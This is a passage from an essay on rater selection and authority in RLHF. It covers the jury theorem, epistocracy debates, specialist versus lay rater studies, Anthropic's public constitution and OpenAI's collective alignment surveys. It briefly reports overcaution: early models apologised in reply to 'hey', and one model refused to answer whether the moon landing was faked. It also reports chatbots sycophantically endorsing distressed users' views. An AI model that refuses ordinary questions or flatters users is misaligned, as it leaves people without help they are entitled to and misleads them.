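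Consistency looks like the most neutral test of raters' competence, because it does not require the developer to know the right answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives examples of inconsistency from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it. Another gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a more graphic version. On pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 17 percent of the time.

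Even this test involves some judgment. One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and there were only three such pairs. In one pair, the first person asks how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app without exploiting them, and the second, who claims to be studying the subject, asks for detailed steps. One rater gave the first request 93 and the second 12. The gap may be due to carelessness, but a rater who gave weight to the second person's stated purpose could defend some difference.

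### Many ordinary judges against a few good ones

The Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. If there are n voters, an odd number, and each is right with probability p independently of the others, the chance that the majority is right is:

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), added up from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

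Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. As the group grows, P approaches 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below one half.

| Pool | Chance that each rater is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 15 members of the public | 60% | 79% |
| 101 members of the public | 60% | 98% |
| 15 specialists | 75% | 98% |
| 15 specialists with a shared blind spot | 40% | 21% |

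A large pool of the public can therefore do as well as a small pool of specialists, and hiring specialists is cheaper only if each costs less than about 6.7 times as much as a member of the public. However, this calculation assumes that everyone in the pool judges the same answer. If a developer collects one judgment per comparison, as OpenAI did for most of InstructGPT's data, 60 percent of the public's labels would be right, compared with 75 percent of the specialists'. The reward model would average out some of the errors by learning from many similar comparisons, but the developer could not count on the theorem's 98 percent.

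The last row of the table shows how specialists can fail. Suppose the 15 specialists are doctors who usually judge medical answers well but tend to overlook how an answer might pressure disabled patients. On questions where this matters, each doctor is right only 40 percent of the time. Their majority is right 21 percent of the time, which is worse than one doctor alone, and adding more doctors who overlook the same thing would lower that figure further.

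Replacing five of the doctors with disabled people would help. If the disabled raters are right 80 percent of the time on these questions, the mixed pool's majority is right 61 percent of the time. On ordinary medical questions, where the disabled raters might be right 60 percent of the time, the majority's accuracy falls from 98 to 95 percent. If a tenth of all questions involve the blind spot, overall accuracy rises only from 91 to 92 percent, but far fewer of the errors fall on disabled patients. Disabled people make up a third of the pool in this example because their knowledge is useful, regardless of their share of the population.

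Members of the public can also share mistaken beliefs. The theorem assumes that raters' mistakes are independent, so that one person being wrong about a question doesn't make the next person any more likely to be wrong. Suppose each person is right 70 percent of the time on four fifths of questions. The remaining fifth are misleading, perhaps because a common myth points to the wrong answer, and on these each person is right only 20 percent of the time. On average, each person is right 60 percent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of 101 people would be right about 98 percent of the time. Instead, the majority will be right on almost all the ordinary questions and wrong on almost all the misleading ones, so its accuracy will be about 80 percent, even with a million raters.

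RLHF usually relies on a similar assumption. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that combining labels recovers the right target if each label is a noisy sample of the same stable preference. If something pushes most raters in the same direction, collecting more labels only makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

A confident tone seems to mislead raters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists "confidence bias", in which raters prefer a fluent wrong answer, and suggests fact-checking and expert labels as remedies. Petrova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hosking and others in which human raters gave too little weight to factual errors and favoured assertive answers. They also report evidence that people give more weight than advanced language models do to whether an answer agrees with their own position, and are less likely to notice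 errors. An assertive tone might mislead raters of every age and income in the same way, in which case matching the pool to the census would not cancel out the mistake.

### Does selecting for knowledge select for privilege?

The philosopher David Estlund's objection to epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, also applies to selecting raters for competence. Even if educated people know more about politics, they are also more likely to come from advantaged groups, and may share biases that harm their judgment more than their education helps it. These biases could be hidden even from the people who have them. Estlund thinks political power must be justifiable to every reasonable point of view, so he doesn't need to prove that the biases exist; it is enough that someone could reasonably suspect them.

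The philosopher Jason Brennan, who defends epistocracy, accepts much of the factual premise. In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), he notes that on American surveys of political knowledge, White people score higher on average than Black people, men higher than women, and richer people higher than poorer ones. Using such a quiz to select voters or raters would therefore produce a disproportionately White, male and wealthy group.

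In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, Brennan responds separately to the objection's complaints about fairness and harm. He argues that a concern for fair procedures does not lead to equal voting rights for everyone. On harm, he thinks the objection does not apply to some forms of epistocracy, and that the case against the others depends on questionable assumptions about how people vote.

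Brennan has proposed a form of epistocracy that uses statistics to correct for demographics. Everybody votes, reports their demographic details and takes a short test of basic knowledge. Statisticians then estimate how a public with the same demographics would have voted if everyone had done well on the test.

A developer could do the same with ratings. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters belong to group A and 30 to group B, as in the population. Forty-two people from A and six from B pass a test of relevant knowledge. Among those who pass, 60 percent of A and 20 percent of B approve of an answer. If the developer counts everyone who passed equally, 55 percent approve, because A makes up seven eighths of them. If she weights the groups by their shares of the population, approval is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48 percent, and the answer no longer has a majority.

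This correction removes the advantage A gained from passing the test more often. It also uses six people's ratings to represent 30, which assumes that the other 24 would have agreed with them if they had known more. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, explain why that assumption is doubtful. They compare knowledge to statins, drugs that reduce the risk of heart disease. People who take statins can still have a higher risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people already at high risk. Likewise, knowledge may improve each person's judgment, but the people who acquire it may still judge worse than others because whatever led them to acquire it also biases them.

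For example, some people may learn about politics because their affluent circles treat such knowledge as a mark of sophistication, and these circles may also shape what they think is right. Others learn about it because they are committed to a party, and committed partisans tend to interpret evidence in their party's favour. A census records neither motive. The six people from B who passed the test might be the most partisan or the best connected in their group, so giving their views B's full weight would not reveal what the rest of B would think if they were better informed.

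Ingham and Wiens think there is no reason to expect knowledgeable voters to choose better, but they deny that this counts in favour of universal suffrage. Less knowledgeable people have biases of their own, and some philosophers have therefore used the argument against democratic reforms. So Estlund's objection takes away one of a developer's reasons for preferring a pool of specialists, but it isn't evidence that a representative pool judges more accurately.

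The objection also applies much less to some questions than to others. Ingham and Wiens's argument depends on having no direct way to measure who votes correctly, since people reasonably disagree about which policy is best. But a developer can directly measure who judges drug doses correctly, by giving pharmacologists and members of the public 200 answers with known errors and counting how many errors each group catches. If the pharmacologists catch more, it doesn't matter that they are richer or better educated than average, because the score already includes any effect of their biases on this task. No such test exists for the morality of assisted dying, so the objection applies fully there.

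Estlund also argues that even real expertise does not give a person a right to rule. He calls the opposite view the expert/boss fallacy, which *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* describes as treating expertise as a sufficient reason for power over others. Brennan answers that he needs only a weaker claim, that incompetence can be a reason for someone not to have power. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, he argues that universal suffrage is unjust because it exposes people to incompetent decisions, and that restricted suffrage is unjust because not every reasonable person could accept it. He considers restricted suffrage the lesser injustice. For a developer, then, showing that a random panel is incompetent on some question would count against letting it decide, but would not by itself justify giving the decision to doctors.

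### How specialists and the public rate the same answers

Evidence about specialists and lay raters is mixed, and much of it comes from mental health, where people increasingly use chatbots for support. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 respond to Reddit posts by distressed people in its default style, as a close friend and as a therapist. They looked at how often a response endorsed the writer's interpretation of events, for example by agreeing that a partner had behaved badly. Responses written as a friend did this more often than those written as a therapist, which more often suggested another way to see the situation.

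Ninety-four American adults and two people with clinical training then looked for such behaviour in a sample of the responses. Of 30 cases where both trained raters saw endorsement, a majority of the roughly three lay raters per case saw it in 18 (60 percent). The lay raters also found the friend's and the therapist's responses about equally helpful (average scores of 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4). A developer who trained a model on helpfulness ratings would therefore have had little sign that one response reinforced the writer's view and the other questioned it.

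This is good evidence that specialists notice something the public often misses, but weaker evidence that they judge it better. The two trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement, at 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The average lay score matched the average trained score about as well, at 0.41, although averages tend to agree more than individuals do. Two language models did better, at 0.63 and 0.65. Endorsement can also be appropriate, as when someone has suffered an injustice. The study did not track what happened to people who received such responses.

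*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that in 48 percent of conversations where experts judged a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the same reply validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts differed in this way. But a single unusual crowdworker was enough for a conversation to count toward the 48 percent, so a majority of crowdworkers may have been wrong much less often.

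Specialists can also disagree badly. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to researcher-written messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists used the same scoring guide, yet their agreement scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below a common minimum of 0.40. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most. On some measures, two psychiatrists' average ratings differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

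Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had different priorities, not because they were careless. One put safety first, another wanted above all to keep the person talking, and the third paid most attention to culture. The average of their scores would correspond to a response that none of them would recommend. Three people are too few to show how psychiatrists in general divide, but enough to show that hiring specialists does not always remove disagreements about values. Medical training does not settle some of these disagreements, such as how much risk to accept to keep a suicidal person in the conversation.

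The difficulty of the case may matter more than the rater's training. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how specialists, trained non-specialists and language models classified texts. Pairs of specialists' labels matched 93 percent of the time on texts where the language models agreed with one another, but 60 percent of the time where the models disagreed. Agreement among the non-specialists fell by a similar amount.

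The public's preferences can also differ from specialists' judgments of accuracy, though they don't always. For *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. Lay people found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete, but they trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them more accurate. The lay group was small and had an average age of 25, so neither result is strong evidence about the public.

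### What competence filters remove

A developer can recruit a representative pool and then drop the least competent raters, instead of hiring specialists. But the filter may remove people for their opinions. InstructGPT's screening did this openly by testing recruits for agreement with OpenAI's staff, and filters meant to catch careless raters can do it by accident.

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common methods for finding "spammers", raters who click through a task without doing it properly. They used two datasets in which the original researchers had identified spammers by other means. One, DICES, covers the safety of chatbot conversations, and 19 of its 123 raters were spammers. All three methods score raters by their pattern of answers, and two give higher scores to raters who agree with others.

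The methods worked best when they removed only the worst 2 to 4 percent of raters. Once they removed more than about 5 percent, they increasingly threw out people who disagreed with the rest, so the average of the remaining labels moved away from the average among genuine raters. Most spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. If that answer is the most popular one, the spammer will often agree with the majority, so a filter based on agreement can keep the spammer while removing a thoughtful dissenter.

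Some newer projects test for effort instead. The company behind the HUMAINE comparisons used a language model to detect one-word messages and repeated pasting, and removed people after three warnings. Less than 1.6 percent of the sample was removed. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Meta's Community Alignment project used attention tests, asked raters to justify their choices, and removed more than 350 people who had failed several checks. Tests like these have less to do with a rater's values, although asking for a written justification may favour people who write easily.

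Consistency filters are harder to judge. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports the best-known result in its abstract, that filtering out very inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of the prompts in PluriHarms. The appendix supports a smaller figure. The researchers split raters by consistency at the median and simulated panels of five. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of consistent raters reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11 percent), and panels of inconsistent raters reversed it on another 11 (7 percent). The 18.6 percent seems to be the sum of the two, so it overstates the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

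Eleven percent is still a large change, but the test made reversals likely. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) used requests chosen to be borderline, on which a small shift in the ratings can change the majority. The filter also removed half the raters. Removing a random half would have reversed some verdicts too, but the researchers did not make that comparison.

The consistent raters were also stricter, rating the requests 13 points more harmful on average than the inconsistent raters did. Careful people may see more danger, but the gap may also partly reflect how the study measured consistency. The measure compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of requests. The requests on each theme ranged from mild to serious, so someone who distinguished carefully between them could appear inconsistent, while someone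 who rated everything to do with privacy as very harmful would appear consistent. A developer who used this filter might select stricter raters instead of more careful ones.

Race, sex, age, education, income and politics hardly predicted how consistent a person was, so the filter would have changed the pool's average judgment while leaving its demographic make-up roughly the same. A company could match its pool to the census before and after applying the filter, and truthfully report both times that the pool was representative.

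A filter for education or knowledge would change the pool's demographics. In the United States, requiring a degree would exclude about two thirds of adults. In PluriHarms, more educated raters tended to judge requests less harmful, as did men and liberals. Raters' recorded traits explained only 2.3 percent of the variation in ratings, so the average effect of a filter would be small, though it could decide a close case. A developer could select for competence by education, which would make the pool slightly more permissive, or by consistency, which would make it stricter.

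### Matching the rater to the question

Coyne proposes that a developer split the evaluation of an answer into parts, such as accuracy, offensiveness and tone, and collect each kind of judgment from the people suited to give it. For the dosage of a medicine, Coyne recommends expert raters, whose judgments count as evidence about a fact. For offensiveness, the developer should consult the community's standards, while tone can follow the company's preference. A representative panel should have authority on political controversies.

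This is better than asking one pool everything. It lets pharmacologists overrule the public about doses without giving them extra votes on assisted dying, and it removes the pressure to choose between an accurate pool and a representative one. Coyne acknowledges that it costs more and that someone still has to decide how much each part counts when the parts conflict.

The developer first has to decide which questions are factual. Coyne calls the choice of role "effectively a metaethical question", because it depends on whether a standard exists independently of what people think. A developer who believes that moral facts exist, and that some people know them better than others, would ask those people about the ethics of assisted dying, while one who thinks morality depends on what a community accepts would poll the community.

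Even for Coyne, the nature of the standard does not always decide who should judge. One of the political examples is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to discuss it. There is a fact about who won, but Coyne gives the question to a representative panel because refusing raises issues of democratic legitimacy. In the dosage example, likewise, a pharmacologist should judge whether a model has stated a lethal dose correctly, but whether it should state one at all depends partly on how to weigh a dying person's freedom against the danger to somebody in a temporary crisis.

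Most sentences are easy to classify, but how the difficult ones are classified can determine what the model says. Take the claim that legal safeguards protect disabled patients from pressure. Suppose 80 percent of doctors and 40 percent of the public think a model should be able to say this without qualification. The model will do so if the developer classes the claim as a medical fact, but not if she classes it as a political controversy. Disabled raters might reject both labels and see it as a question about consequences that they are best placed to answer. Disagreement among specialists suggests that a question may be harder to classify than it looks, but it doesn't show whether they disagree about evidence or about values. Jafari and colleagues had to interview the psychiatrists in their study to find out.

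A second compromise is to keep the representative panel but inform it. Members might read a briefing and question doctors, disabled people and lawyers before they judge an answer. This could make them more competent without changing who is on the panel, and it leaves the moral judgment with them. But a shared briefing also makes their mistakes less independent. Suppose 101 people who would each have been right 60 percent of the time, independently of one another, all follow a briefing that is right 90 percent of the time. Each person becomes more accurate, but the accuracy of their majority falls from 98 percent to 90. If a shared misconception had limited their majority to 80 percent, as in the earlier example, the briefing would make the majority more accurate too.

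The briefing's writer also has to decide what to present as fact and what as opinion. A writer who lists the effectiveness of safeguards as a fact takes a position that some panel members would contest. Using several briefings from rival sides would reduce each writer's influence and keep the members' errors more independent, but it could also make a well-established fact look like just another opinion.

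A third option is to weight raters by skill within each demographic group, so that each group keeps its share of the total weight. When independent raters answer a factual question with two equally likely answers, combining their answers is most accurate if each rater's weight is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance that the rater is right. Someone who is right 75 percent of the time gets a weight of 1.10, which is 2.7 times the 0.41 given to someone who is right 60 percent of the time. If five of 20 disabled raters are right 75 percent of the time and the other 15 are right 60 percent of the time, the five have 47 percent of the group's weight instead of 25 percent.

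This prevents a skill test from shifting power between the groups the developer has chosen to protect. Within a group, however, Ingham and Wiens's problem remains, since the members who do well on the test may be wealthier or more partisan than the rest. The developer also needs questions with known answers to estimate anyone's p, so she can measure skill only on matters she has already classed as factual.

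The formula also gives bad results if she then uses the weights for moral questions. A rater who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight. This makes sense for factual questions, because if someone is usually wrong about doses, their choice of an answer is evidence against it. But if she applied the same weight to the ethics of assisted dying, that rater's objection would count as a vote in favour.

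## When does a representative panel have authority, beyond supplying data?

Suppose a polling firm asks 1,000 people, matched to the census, whether a chatbot should argue for legalizing assisted dying, and 60 percent say no. A developer who has her model argue for it anyway may be ignoring useful information, but she has broken no obligation to those 1,000 people. A jury of twelve is a far worse sample of the public, yet a judge who jailed a defendant after the jury had acquitted him would be abusing her power. The jury has authority over the judge that the respondents lack over the developer, and better sampling would not give it to them.

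### What a panel needs besides the right proportions

Random selection is one possible source of a panel's authority. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero defends it in *Against Elections* (2014). He argues that voters can't hold politicians to account on most issues because they don't know what the politicians are doing, so powerful interests can capture the people who make the laws. He proposes that randomly chosen citizens make laws instead, in assemblies that each deal with a single policy area. Nobody can buy influence over the members before the draw, and as a group they resemble the public more than politicians do.

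Guerrero's assemblies are chosen by lottery, but they also hear from experts and have the legal power to make laws. Random selection alone could not give them that power. Twelve people drawn at random from a town would not gain the right to decide how their neighbours bring up their children. Ordinary raters are not even chosen by lottery, since they apply for the work and the company chooses among the applicants.

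Coyne adds that the developer must consent to the panel's authority. Consent explains why a company would be bound, much as someone who agrees to arbitration is bound by the ruling. But a company could also agree to obey a council of bishops, so its consent can't explain why representative people should decide. The company's consent also doesn't bind a user who dislikes the panel's decision, because she hasn't agreed to anything. The panel's authority over her depends on whether the process was fair.

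Coyne notes that developers seldom consent explicitly, and looks for signs of consent in the instructions they give raters. Asking raters whether a system should be able to produce an output at all invites them to make a decision, while asking which output best fits company policy does not. OpenAI told its InstructGPT contractors to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves unclear whose idea of harm they should apply.

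A panel also needs independence. A company that can retrain, overrule or dismiss members whenever it dislikes their decisions has not given up any control. Coyne argues that raters can be independent even though the company designs their task and pays them, because governments create agencies to supervise government itself and then stay at arm's length. That independence usually depends on a legal mandate and on officials whom a minister cannot easily remove. The InstructGPT contractors, by contrast, had to agree with OpenAI's researchers to get the work, and took their hard cases to those same researchers.

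Authority may not require deliberation, because voters in a referendum can decide without discussing anything. Deliberation matters more for a small panel, whose members decide on behalf of millions of people who take no part. Those people can reasonably ask whether the members listened to opposing arguments. A rater usually works alone and hears no arguments.

Finally, voters cannot vote out a panel chosen by lottery as they can a member of parliament. This objection is weaker if Guerrero is right that elections give voters little real control. A panel could also account for itself by publishing its reasons, hearing complaints and letting a later panel reverse its decisions. But the public does not usually know who a company's raters are or what they decided, so it cannot complain about particular judgments.

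### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and a research group called the Collective Intelligence Project tried to let the public write a model's principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the country on age, gender, income and geography, but the survey company's data did not allow them to match race. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The published average of 34 votes per person seems to be the average per statement.)

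To take part, people had to say they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this screening, many submissions were confused or off-topic. Huang and colleagues assumed the screening would not bias the sample much, because 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But a person can have heard of ChatGPT without reading about or discussing it. The sample matched the public on age and income but not on interest in AI, and people who had not recently done both had no say in how a chatbot should behave.

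The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements it judged duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or infeasible, which left 275. In its blog post on the experiment, Anthropic gives the example of a removed proposal to restrict AI for people with a criminal record, and grants that reasonable people could disagree with such removals.

To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. An algorithm sorted participants into two groups, A and B, by their pattern of votes. Each statement's score was the share of A that agreed with it multiplied by the share of B that did:

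score = P(agree in A) × P(agree in B)

If 86 percent of each group agrees with a statement, its score is 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74, so it would pass the cut-off of 0.723. If everyone in A and 60 percent of B agree, the score is only 0.60 and the statement would fail, even though overall agreement is also about 86 percent because A was nearly twice as large as B.

A statement needed much more than a majority to pass, and the smaller group could block it, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. But the score does not protect a minority that the algorithm has not identified as a group. If a slur targeted 5 percent of the people in each group, and only they objected to a rule permitting it, the rule would score 0.90 and pass easily.

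The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, because they thought training was more likely to work with a similar text. They merged overlapping statements and reworded each one as an instruction to prefer one response over another, which produced 75 principles. Huang and colleagues do not mention participants voting on the final wording. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) later used these principles to judge the models in its sortition experiment.

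The researchers had also written 21 statements to start the voting, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. They doubted the statements made much difference, because participants soon had many others to vote on. But at least six of the 21 closely match principles in the final text, including one against endorsing torture and one against threatening humanity. Participants might well have written something similar without seeing these.

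The search for consensus had a larger effect. Participants disagreed over whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, so neither position became a principle. Most of the principles that passed are uncontroversial, such as telling the truth and treating people with respect. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. On assisted dying, the model should prefer balanced information about all sides under one principle, and the response least likely to let a person come to harm under another. The public did not decide which principle should take priority, although people most need an authority on questions where they disagree.

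About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) presented the partial overlap as a sign of how removed Silicon Valley can be from everyone else, but an idea may be missing from a list only because the people who wrote it didn't think of it.

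Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They did equally well on language and math tests. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, though Anthropic calls the difference small. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists believe it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

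Both models' answers to political survey questions were closer to liberals' answers than to conservatives'. The public's model matched every ideological group 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the other model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's wish for an impartial AI. So a model that follows a public's instructions more closely can match that public's opinions less closely. However, Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution.

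Staff also made value judgments during training. Early versions of both models prioritized harmlessness so heavily that they answered "hey" with an apology for their previous responses. Anthropic fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight, which meant deciding how to balance harmlessness against helpfulness.

The experiment gave participants little authority. They voted on one another's statements without discussing them, although Anthropic called the process online deliberation. They read in the invitation that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", but Anthropic had no obligation to adopt the result, and Claude continued to follow a constitution that employees had curated. In 2024, Anthropic did add a principle from the experiment, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

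### OpenAI's surveys

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, with the judgments of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. All of them could read English. About a third lived in the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's population, so the pool was diverse but not proportionate to world population. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree, and explained the rankings.

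Participants ranked the answers without commenting on the Model Spec itself, and OpenAI had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by how well they followed the document. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI had already trained the model on data about human preferences, which may explain part of the agreement, so this is weaker support for the document than it seems. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

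Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed changes. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news report, gives the main examples. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support among the participants, because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. It put off allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research.

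OpenAI overrode the participants because they had considered each prompt in isolation, and someone who reads a persuasive message to a single voter may not think of a campaign that sends millions. But a panel with authority would have heard this argument and made the final decision itself. OpenAI made the decision after hearing the participants' views, and did not check with them whether its proposals reflected what they meant. It lists this omission among the study's limitations, and also concedes that a process with so many automated parts may not offer enough legitimacy.

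In January 2026 OpenAI released CoVal, a dataset based on the same participants' answers (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). It contains about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. One criterion asks the model to state a clear moral objection, and another asks it to keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone. A shorter version of the dataset, which keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, omits both. As with Anthropic's constitution, a summary of what people agree on doesn't settle what they disagree on, so someone still has to decide.

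Hitzig and colleagues then tested the criteria on new answers with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time. The researchers emphasise that the criteria reflect the participants' views, not OpenAI's. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports 233,319 comparisons for a similar source of evidence, Meta's Community Alignment. Both CoVal and Community Alignment provide evidence of what participants wanted, but neither dataset commits a company to act on it.

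OpenAI describes its current procedure in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anyone at the company can propose a change to the spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. They consider public feedback among other things, but the description includes no public vote or veto. Elsewhere OpenAI has written that deciding which values AI systems should ultimately embody "requires societal deliberation and collective input". It uses surveys to collect that input, though its staff still make the decision.

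### Claiming the public's authority while keeping control

Suppose a company announces that a representative panel decided what its model says about assisted dying, but the company had dropped panellists who disagreed too often with its staff. When a family complains about an answer, the company replies that the public chose it. Coyne calls this misattribution, where a developer's public account of what raters do does not match how it uses them. The company keeps control of the model while appearing to share the blame with people who had little influence, which Coyne suggests calling "responsibility laundering".

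Screening raters for agreement is not deceptive in itself. OpenAI did it for InstructGPT, but also stated that it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences, so it claimed no public mandate. Huang and colleagues likewise avoid claiming that their participants expressed the will of the American public. Anthropic's blog post goes further and suggests that members of the public "collectively directed the behavior of a large language model". That description is generous, because staff chose the participants, the cut-off and the final wording. But the post also lists those choices, so readers can judge the claim.

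One way to test a claim that a panel has authority is to look for a panel decision that the company opposed but carried out. If there is none, the panel may still have had authority, but outsiders have little evidence of it. In OpenAI's 2025 survey, the company's preference on tailored political content prevailed over the participants'.

Giving a panel real authority may leave people harmed by the model with nobody to hold responsible, because the company can fairly say that it was not free to interfere. Coyne counts this as a reason to leave some decisions with developers. Another is that companies have a stake in how their products communicate, which matters most for questions of style, such as whether a model should sound excited or neutral.

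### Should the public decide at all?

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he argues that these decisions do not generally require the kind of legitimacy that public participation is supposed to provide, and that participation duplicates the work of existing institutions. He adds that it takes time and money, which can create new injustices, and that participants may overlook moral problems. He does not think participation is the right remedy for the injustices that prompt these calls, and would rather make the public bodies that already govern AI more democratic.

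His point about existing institutions counts strongly against company panels. Every adult citizen can vote for members of their country's parliament, which can legislate on assisted dying and, within constitutional limits, on what chatbots may tell patients. It is hard to see why 1,000 people recruited by a company should have a better claim to decide. But parliaments have not told companies how a model should answer most moral questions, and could hardly foresee them all. Where the law leaves a choice open, the company will make it, whether or not it consults a panel.

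Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI all fail to give someone who reasonably disagrees with a morally controversial output a good reason to accept it. The reason could be epistemic, meaning that the method is likely to find the right answer, or political, meaning that it settles the matter fairly. If a model argues for assisted dying because most raters preferred that answer, the rater who opposes it on religious grounds can reply that they are no better judges of morality than she is, and that nobody authorised them to decide for her. A panel that met the conditions above would have a better answer to her objection about authorisation, but not to her objection about moral judgement.

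Steingrüber and Baum are more sympathetic to democratic methods but doubt that these are enough on their own. They distinguish the hope that public participation will produce better rules from the hope that it will prevent illegitimate power over people. They think democratic alignment faces serious difficulties in achieving the second, and they propose combining expert judgment and public participation with safeguards against monopoly. If a single company supplied everyone, people who lost even a fair vote on its rules could not switch to another model.

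Defenders of advisory panels can accept much of this criticism, because a panel doesn't need a right to rule to improve on a decision that staff would otherwise make alone. Conitzer and colleagues expect wider input to make systems fairer, catch things that a narrow group would miss, and win broader acceptance. Anthropic's experiment offers some evidence that wider input catches omissions, since its participants asked for accessibility for disabled people, which the company's own constitution had not specifically addressed. A panel can also put pressure on a company that publishes the panel's recommendations, because the company then has to explain why it rejected any of them.

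But a company can also set up an advisory panel instead of giving up any power. Huang and colleagues warn that their method could distract from the need for public input into how AI companies are run.

A company could instead give a panel a limited but binding power, such as a veto. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies procedures in which a group rules out unacceptable options and someone else chooses among the rest. Under one of these procedures, a minority can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and rank it low enough, and larger minorities can block more options. In the earlier example, a slur targets five members of a panel of 100. If there were 21 candidate rules for the model and all five ranked the one permitting the slur last, they could block it. With only 20 candidates they could not, so a company that drew up the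 list could decide whether the minority's veto had any effect.
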